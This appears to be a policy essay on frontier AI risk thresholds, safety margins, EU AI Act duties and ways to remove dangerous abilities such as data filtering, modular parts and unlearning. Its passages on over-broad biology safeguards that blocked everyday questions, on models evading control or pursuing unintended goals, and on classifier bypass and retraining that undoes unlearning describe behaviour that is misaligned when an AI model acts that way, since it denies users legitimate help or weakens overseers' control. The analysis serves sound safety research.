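The leading developers' lists differ. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* names other areas for which OpenAI was still developing tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) has four thresholds.

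| Danger | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | yes | yes | yes |
| Cyberattacks | yes | yes | no |
| Automated AI research | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmful manipulation | yes, exploratory | no, separate policies | no |
| Models that evade human control | yes, at a lower level | tests in development | yes |

Anthropic's policy therefore had no threshold for hacking, the ability that made Claude Mythos Preview dangerous. Anthropic states that its decision to withhold the model from general release did not come from the policy's requirements. The company had considered the danger, tested for hacking anyway, and acted on what it found, but its rules would have allowed it to release the model.

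OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework treated "unknown unknowns" as a separate threat category, and the second dropped it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI now plans to revise the framework once such dangers become known, which defeats the purpose of the category. His objection seems right, but the category gives testers nothing specific to test, so it helps only if it also gives someone the time, money and duty to look for unknown dangers.

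### Triggers that don't need a list

Training compute is the simplest general warning sign because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy required a full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts improvements in training efficiency as well as computing power.

A trigger based on training computation applies to very large new models but misses most improvements made afterwards. Toolformer's training with tools added only about 0.1% to its computation, yet improved some of its scores as much as a more than tenfold increase would have. A fixed trigger also becomes outdated. Suppose training efficiency triples every year. Abilities that take 10^25 operations this year will take about 3.3 × 10^24 next year and 1.1 × 10^24 the year after, so a model with the same abilities will no longer set off a trigger at 10^25.

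An index such as the ECI measures results, so it includes gains from post-training. A rule could require full tests after every rise of 0.2 units on the index's original scale, which is enough to double the predicted time horizon. At the pace Ho and colleagues measured, this would mean testing every four to five months, and sooner after a leap. The rule would probably have triggered full tests of Mythos Preview, which was also ahead of trend in general ability. It could miss a model whose developer had specialised in one dangerous skill, and neither kind of trigger shows which abilities to look for.

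### How wide a margin has to be

Suppose a developer tests for cyber ability every three months and wants stronger safeguards on any model that can carry out a 20-hour attack alone. The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small company, is about that long. In February, the institute estimated that the length of the security tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months of progress at that rate would multiply the length by 2^(3/4.7), or about 1.6, so an alert threshold of 13 hours looks safe.

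But that margin covers only ordinary progress. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's trend. If a lead like that appeared just after a test, there would be ten months' worth of progress by the next test instead of three.

| Possible change before the next test | Months of ordinary progress | Growth in task length | Alert threshold needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On trend | 3 | 1.6 times | 13 hours |
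| Seven months ahead | 10 | 4.4 times | 4.6 hours |
| Thirteen months ahead | 16 | 10.6 times | 1.9 hours |

(Thirteen months is the upper end of Epoch AI's interval. The conversion is rough, since Epoch AI and the institute used different tests.)

A model that can complete eight-hour attacks would not set off the 13-hour alert, but it could reach 35 hours by the next test. If the developer needs two more months to build safeguards, the margin has to cover twelve months instead of ten, and the alert threshold falls to 3.4 hours. Testing every month would only shorten the ten-month margin to eight. A threshold of 1.9 hours would cover nearly everything, but every leading model would probably set it off, so it would not help anyone decide which models need attention.

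If a large jump in ability comes with a new model, testing that model before anyone uses it protects better than a wide safety margin. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic for the first time arranged a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before wide use inside the company. A margin is still necessary for gains that come without a new model, such as from a better tool.

Anthropic's first policy shows how hard it is to quantify the margin. It required a sixfold buffer in effective compute, with tests after every fourfold increase, which left a factor of 1.5 for surprises. In a later version, the company uses ninefold growth a year as an example of ordinary progress. At that rate, a factor of 1.5 covers about two months. The buffer would have to be about 14-fold to cover both the gap between tests and a seven-month lead.

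In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not give confident predictions. It dropped the sixfold figure. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because it had found that the shorter interval led to rushed work. Anthropic now publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model.

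### Looking for abilities nobody listed

In an open-ended search, testers try a model on whatever tasks they can think of. This is the only remedy aimed directly at unlisted abilities. CFG compares it to an Easter egg hunt in which nobody knows how many eggs there are.

The method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake might also help estimate how many abilities are missing from the list. Suppose one team finds 20 unlisted abilities and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the abilities the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the unlisted abilities, which suggests a total of 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The number remaining is probably higher, because an ability that one team finds hard to notice is usually hard for the other to notice too. Searches also miss abilities that depend on a tool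 nobody has built yet.

Another option is to release a model to a few people first. CFG quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a developer has to release a model to a million people to discover some of its abilities. If one user in 100,000 comes across a certain ability, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 1% chance of revealing it, while a release to a million people would reveal it to about ten. A small trial is therefore a poor way to find rare abilities. Its advantage is that fewer people can misuse them, and the developer can withdraw access. (A developer that has published a model's parameters can't.)

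Who takes part also affects which new skills are noticed. The organisations that received Mythos Preview maintain software, so they were likely to notice new security skills but not new skills in biology. On 30 November, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause in release doesn't limit what a model can do inside the company.

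Incident reports can reveal abilities that no tester imagined, but only after someone has used them and only if someone traces the harm to a model. They work best for abilities that cause many small harms before a large one. They come too late to prevent a catastrophe that results from the first serious use of an ability.

Retesting after release catches gains from new prompts and tools, at least for abilities on the list. Google DeepMind's rules for repeating a full assessment mainly concern new versions of a model. If an outsider builds better agent software for an old version, the company has to notice through its monitoring. It could close much of this gap by rerunning its tests on every model still in use whenever agent software improves substantially.

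### How European law handles generality

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models as a class, whatever their users do with them. It defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a rule of thumb that the model took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. GPT-3, at 3.1 × 10^23 operations, would meet it. A model trained with as much computation that could only transcribe speech would not count, because it lacks generality.

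The EU AI Act imposes stricter duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes this of any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 290 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter, would just exceed this threshold. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its benchmark scores or number of users.

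This seems a sensible use of a compute trigger, since it decides only which developers must examine their models closely. Those developers must then test the models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The weakness is that the Act ties systemic risk largely to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", so it still relies on people being able to foresee a model's effects.

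The Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, partly addresses the problem of an incomplete list. Developers who follow it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, and their testing must include open-ended searches for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin in case their tests didn't bring out the model's full abilities or those abilities improve after the assessment. The Code doesn't specify how much searching is enough or how wide the margin should be.

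The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta declined.

### Deciding before the evidence is complete

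The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI abilities improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Developers have sometimes dealt with this by taking precautions when they cannot rule out a danger. According to the same report, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Given the results of Active Site's laboratory trial with novices, this concern may have been unfounded.

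OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability in its forthcoming Astra model, meaning ability that could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm. GPT-6 Astra later broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, which suggests that OpenAI was right not to wait for certainty. Acting whenever a dangerous ability can't be ruled out will produce both correct warnings and false alarms, and developers can accept some false alarms if the burden of the safeguards is much smaller than the harm they might prevent.

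It is becoming harder to rule dangers out. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results looked roughly on trend. Assessments that rely on the trend are least reliable when an ability jumps ahead of it.

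In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on goals nobody intended. Their best guess was that the claim was correct as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

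The argument that a model is safe because it can't do enough damage weakens with every general improvement. The developer has to keep showing that the model can't do that damage, including through abilities that nobody has tested. Safeguards that worked on a more capable model would not have this problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its analysis.

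In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. So even experts with unusually good access could not be sure whether the models had crossed it, although the ability was on the list.

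### Whether precaution has a stopping point

If testing can never prove that an ability is absent, a rule requiring such proof would block every release, even of models much weaker than those already in use. Delay also has drawbacks, since a model that can find flaws in software is useful to the people who need to fix them.

A precautionary rule can have a stopping point if it weighs what another search might find against what the search would cost. Suppose specialists spend 300 days looking for unlisted dangerous abilities and find none. The chance of finding one on another day of similar work is then probably below 1%. If a day costs $10,000, continuing is worthwhile only if a discovery would prevent more than $1 million of harm. It would clearly be worthwhile for a model that might help someone shut down a power grid. The developer could then keep searching, or release the model to a small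 group while the search continues. Amodei (2026) takes a similar position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepting that risk can never be zero and arguing for slower progress rather than a halt.

This answers the objection in principle, but the 1% applies only to searches like those already made, and somebody has to estimate the harm. A developer judging its own product has a financial reason to stop searching early. Competition can also affect when developers stop. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3 made such commitments depend partly on what competitors do, on the grounds that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Google DeepMind likewise considers whether similar models are already public. Under either policy, a company could release a model it would otherwise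 have held back, without learning anything new about what the model can do. Amodei's outline for legislation would take part of the decision away from developers through outside audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, and legal limits on the pace of progress.

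## Whether a dangerous ability can be separated from general ability

A model's general ability would matter much less if a developer could remove one dangerous ability and leave the rest intact. But if a model can attack software because it is good at ordinary programming, removing its ability to attack would also damage skills that programmers want. If the developer removes only what is specific to attacks, a capable model may work it out again from what it still knows.

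### Rare knowledge and common skill

A chemist who doesn't know the dose at which a heart drug becomes poisonous can't derive it from general principles, and has to look it up or repeat the experiments used to measure it. Facts like this appear in a small share of all text, and few other abilities depend on them.

By contrast, a model mainly needs to see a program's code to find a flaw in it, such as a failure to check the length of a user's name. Even if a developer deleted every article about hacking from the training text, a model that had learned to read and debug code would probably still find the flaw.

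So developers should be able to remove dangerous abilities that depend on rare facts, as in parts of biology, with little effect on other abilities. Abilities that depend on common skills, as in software security, should be much harder to remove selectively. Both fields involve some rare facts and some common skills, though. Working out why a biology experiment failed takes general reasoning, and some exploits depend on obscure details of one browser (although a model that reads code well can often find those details in the browser's code).

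### Filtering the training text

The most direct way to keep a model from learning a subject is to leave that subject out of its training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them without text related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a technical list, or about 8% of all documents.

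The team tested the models on fairly harmless knowledge closely related to weapons work. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard test, so the team removed questions whose answers models could guess. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version that made them judge each answer separately. Their scores outside biology didn't measurably fall.

Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this is still not very much training, and they expect good text on the subject to be harder to obtain than computing power. The filtered models also did well when a passage containing the answer came with the question, so a search tool may make up for the knowledge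 they lack. However, anyone who can find the passage by searching could read it without the model.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) found a much smaller effect. Filtering out text about weapons of mass destruction lowered a model's accuracy on related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. This removed a third of the model's margin over guessing, but that margin was so small that the drop was only about three questions in a hundred. Other abilities showed no significant drop, though the mathematics results were noisy.

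Both teams removed whole documents, which wastes harmless text and misses dangerous sentences in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. In an article about growing vegetables indoors, for example, such a filter might hide the words about salmonella and keep the rest.

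The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead reduced the equivalent computing power by a factor of only about 30. If training text grows in step with model size, a 7,000-fold cut in computing power corresponds to a model with about 20 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the main experiments, so the 7,000-fold figure is probably an extrapolation. The filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams. It also got slightly worse at biology, the nearest subject, but not at other sciences or the humanities.

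These results fit the first half of the prediction. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as using toxic language. Some developers already use filtering. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for its open-weights model.

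### Removable parts

A filtered model is no use to a vaccine researcher who needs the missing subject, and training a separate model for each group of users is very expensive. Other teams have therefore tried to confine knowledge of a subject to one part of a model, so that a developer can keep that part for some users and remove it for others.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and set aside a small share of the parameters in each layer for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only those parameters. For some of the other articles, the model made its predictions with the biology parameters switched off, so that it learned to work without them. After training, the team set those parameters to zero. The model was then about as good on general subjects as an ordinary one trained with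 5% less computing power.

This method works better than filtering when some of the relevant text is unlabelled. In a smaller experiment, the team tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on stories in Spanish and English. A fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. The labelled Spanish stories made one part of the model specialise in Spanish, and the unlabelled ones then mostly changed that part too. The rest of the model learned only as much Spanish from the unlabelled text as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens.

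In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) scaled a similar idea to 5 billion parameters. They gave one model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A single training run roughly replaced five runs on filtered data, and switching on several modules together didn't make the model worse.

Cybersecurity was one of the subjects they removed, but the result is only weak evidence against the second half of the prediction. The cybersecurity text consisted of research papers, and the team measured how well a model predicted similar papers, not whether it could still find a flaw in a program. Even with the module off, the model had learned from a large collection of ordinary code, which is where that skill would come from. Roland and colleagues say that clean separation may be impossible when a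 dangerous ability overlaps heavily with useful ones. They also don't know how post-training affects the separation. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks could teach a model to find flaws however carefully its developer had arranged its pretraining.

### Unlearning after training

Removing a subject from a finished model would take far fewer resources. Unlearning methods train the model a little further so that it gives useless answers on the subject, for example by scrambling its internal activity whenever the subject comes up.

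Unlearning results look good until someone trains the model again. In the Wikipedia experiment, a leading unlearning method lost its effect after 13 million tokens of retraining on biology, compared with 92 million for the model whose biology parameters the team had deleted. Rathi and Radford found that a model trained with tokens removed needed 13 times as much text to recover as an unlearned model. When Roland and colleagues tried another unlearning method, retraining reversed most of its effect.

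The quick recovery suggests that the knowledge was still in the model, so unlearning mostly changes what a model usually does and leaves its capability in place. Unlearning may still be useful when users can reach the model only through the developer's service, because they can't retrain it.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns facts. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling particular attention heads can remove a specific capability from a trained model, but notes that researchers have studied the unlearning of capabilities much less than the unlearning of facts.

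### Whether a stronger model could fill the gap

In reply to a post by O'Brien about filtering, one reader objected that a model so easily kept from dangerous knowledge can't be very smart, since anyone who knows plenty of chemistry and biology should be able to work out the rest. If that is right, filtering works only on models too weak to be dangerous.

So far, however, Rathi and Radford have found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, and so have Roland and colleagues. Both groups measured the gap between a filtered model and an unfiltered one of the same size, but that gap can widen while both models improve. If a filtered model trained with 10^26 operations suffered the same 7,000-fold handicap, it would have as much medical knowledge as an unfiltered model trained with about 1.4 × 10^22 operations, roughly the amount used to pretrain Toolformer. That is poor by current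 standards, but well above the level of any model in the experiments.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5 provide evidence that strong models can reason their way into a specialised subject. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and checked the predictions against unpublished laboratory results. It says it did not explicitly train the models for this, yet they beat systems built specially for proteins. The result doesn't show that a filtered model could do the same, because Mythos 5 had presumably read a great deal of ordinary biology. But it makes the boundary between rare knowledge and common skill less clear, because a strong model may be able to estimate some facts that a weak model has to memorise.

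A direct test would be to train a large model on the subjects neighbouring a harmless specialty, but not on the specialty itself, and measure whether its score on the specialty rises as its reasoning improves. The published experiments use models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and most of them measure loss or multiple-choice answers.

### One model released under two names

Anthropic has taken another approach with its strongest models. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in those fields can apply to use Mythos, which has fewer safeguards.

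The safeguards rely on classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When one flags a request to Fable, an older, weaker model answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says the substitute is usually Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. On a test of scientific work by agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the safeguards lowered the score very little on that test.

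Anthropic's decision to release one model in this way implies that it had no version that was excellent at programming and harmless in security, or none that it preferred to release. The abilities may be inseparable, but there are other possible explanations. Separate training runs are expensive, and the research on removable parts is recent and covers only small models. Anthropic staff took part in much of that research, so the company has evidently not given up on separation. Shilov and colleagues also list Anthropic among the developers that filter their pretraining text, but Anthropic says its biology safeguards are still necessary, so whatever it filtered was not enough.

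Anthropic's recent models score as one would expect if coding and attack skills rise together. The table gives their scores as percentages. The security and protein scores come from versions with the safeguards in those areas lifted.

| Test | Fable or Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Fable or Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 32.4 | 45.5 | 49.1 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 56.3 | 62.3 | 69.9 |
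| CyScenarioBench (complete attacks) | 61.7 | 67.6 | 76.3 |
| CVE Rediscovery (finding known flaws) | 78.3 | 81.3 | 89.6 |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1 | 82.6 | 85.1 |

The models rank in the same order on all five tests. This is weak evidence of a common cause, because there are only three models and all come from one company. The protein scores also rise, although protein design has little to do with code. The middle column matters more for policy, because Opus 5.5 is the model Anthropic recommends for everyday coding, and without safeguards it is better at attacks than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted. As general ability rises, developers will have to extend access controls from a few special models to ordinary ones.

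Safeguards against dangerous uses also restrict many legitimate ones. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic said that the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions. The effect varied widely by field, so a programmer might never notice the safeguards while a biologist could hardly use the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the model launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and laboratory results. An update in August cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professionals still couldn't use Fable for drug research.

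Better classifiers can't remove this problem entirely, because some good and bad projects require the same steps. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In such cases, the AI developer has to know who is asking, which is why Anthropic set up programmes to verify researchers. Verification favours established organisations over students and small laboratories, which may find it harder to prove their purpose.

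Users also have to trust the developer to say when a restriction applies. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 also had limits on helping to develop leading language models. Anthropic expected these limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. At first, users couldn't see when they applied. Anthropic later made them visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

The full ability remains in the model, so this approach protects only as well as the classifiers do. Before the June launch, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a general way past them without success, although the UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such bypasses completely, and aims to make them slow and difficult enough to detect. Anyone who stole the model's parameters would have the full ability. For the same reason, access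 control can't protect a model once its developer publishes the parameters, whereas filtering the training data can.

A company could combine the two approaches when the danger comes from rare knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest offering everyone a filtered model and giving trusted users a library of the missing information. Software security has no comparable library that a company could withhold.

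### Limiting generality itself

Filtering and classifiers both require a developer to know which subjects are dangerous, either before training or before someone asks about them. If the developer's list of dangerous abilities is incomplete, both methods will miss something. Some researchers therefore propose building less general systems.

In the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. AlphaFold is extremely good at predicting protein shapes, but it does nothing else and pursues no task on its own. A self-driving car acts on its own, but only on roads. Aguirre would allow powerful tools that have one or two of these properties but stop developers from building systems strong in all three.

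Narrow systems are less likely to have unforeseen abilities outside their subject. A system that only predicts protein shapes, for example, has few abilities that would surprise anyone outside biology. But narrow systems can still be dangerous. A protein designer could help someone make a toxin, and a system trained only to write and repair software would have most of the abilities needed to attack it. How far a narrow system's abilities extend depends on how much its subject has in common with others, and coding has a great deal in common with other subjects.

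Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, proposes building AI that lacks autonomy but keeps the other two properties. The "Scientist AI" that he and colleagues described in 2025 would have no goals of its own. One part would form theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both parts would use explicit probabilities. The system could help human scientists, or it could check another AI system's proposed actions by estimating how likely each is to cause harm and blocking those that are too risky.

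This approach mainly addresses the danger of systems that pursue goals nobody intended. It does much less about misuse, because a system that answers scientific questions accurately can also answer dangerous ones unless someone adds safeguards like Fable's. Someone could also turn it into an agent with software that repeatedly asks it which action would best achieve an aim and carries out the answer. It is uncertain how capable that agent would be. Early agents built by adding software to language models were weak, and developers have since trained models specifically for long tasks. Leaving out that training would probably make autonomy harder to add, though a system that reasons well enough might need little of it.

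A common objection to all such limits is that general systems will outcompete narrow ones, because customers will want whichever works better. Mythos 5's success against specialised protein models supports this objection. But Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 did its best drug-design work by choosing and running specialised protein tools. With those tools and no human help, it matched or beat skilled operators and produced strong candidates for nine of 14 targets. Narrow systems may therefore remain the best at particular calculations while a general system replaces the person who used to operate them.

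The same example illustrates the other main objection, that people can combine narrow systems into a general one, as in Drexler's theory of AI services. He and colleagues found that a model can master single operations and still be poor at sequences of them, so a person or a program has to plan how the narrow systems work together. If a person does the planning, the combined system can do only what that person has the time and skill to direct. A program that can plan the work across many subjects is itself general and autonomous, so Aguirre's limits would have to apply to it.

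If only one company accepted such limits, its competitors would sell the agents that its customers most want. Aguirre therefore wants governments to impose the limits, partly by capping the computing power that developers use to train and run their systems. A cap doesn't distinguish a general system from a narrow one, so regulators would still need tests of generality. They would also have to tighten the cap as developers learned to get more ability from the same computation.
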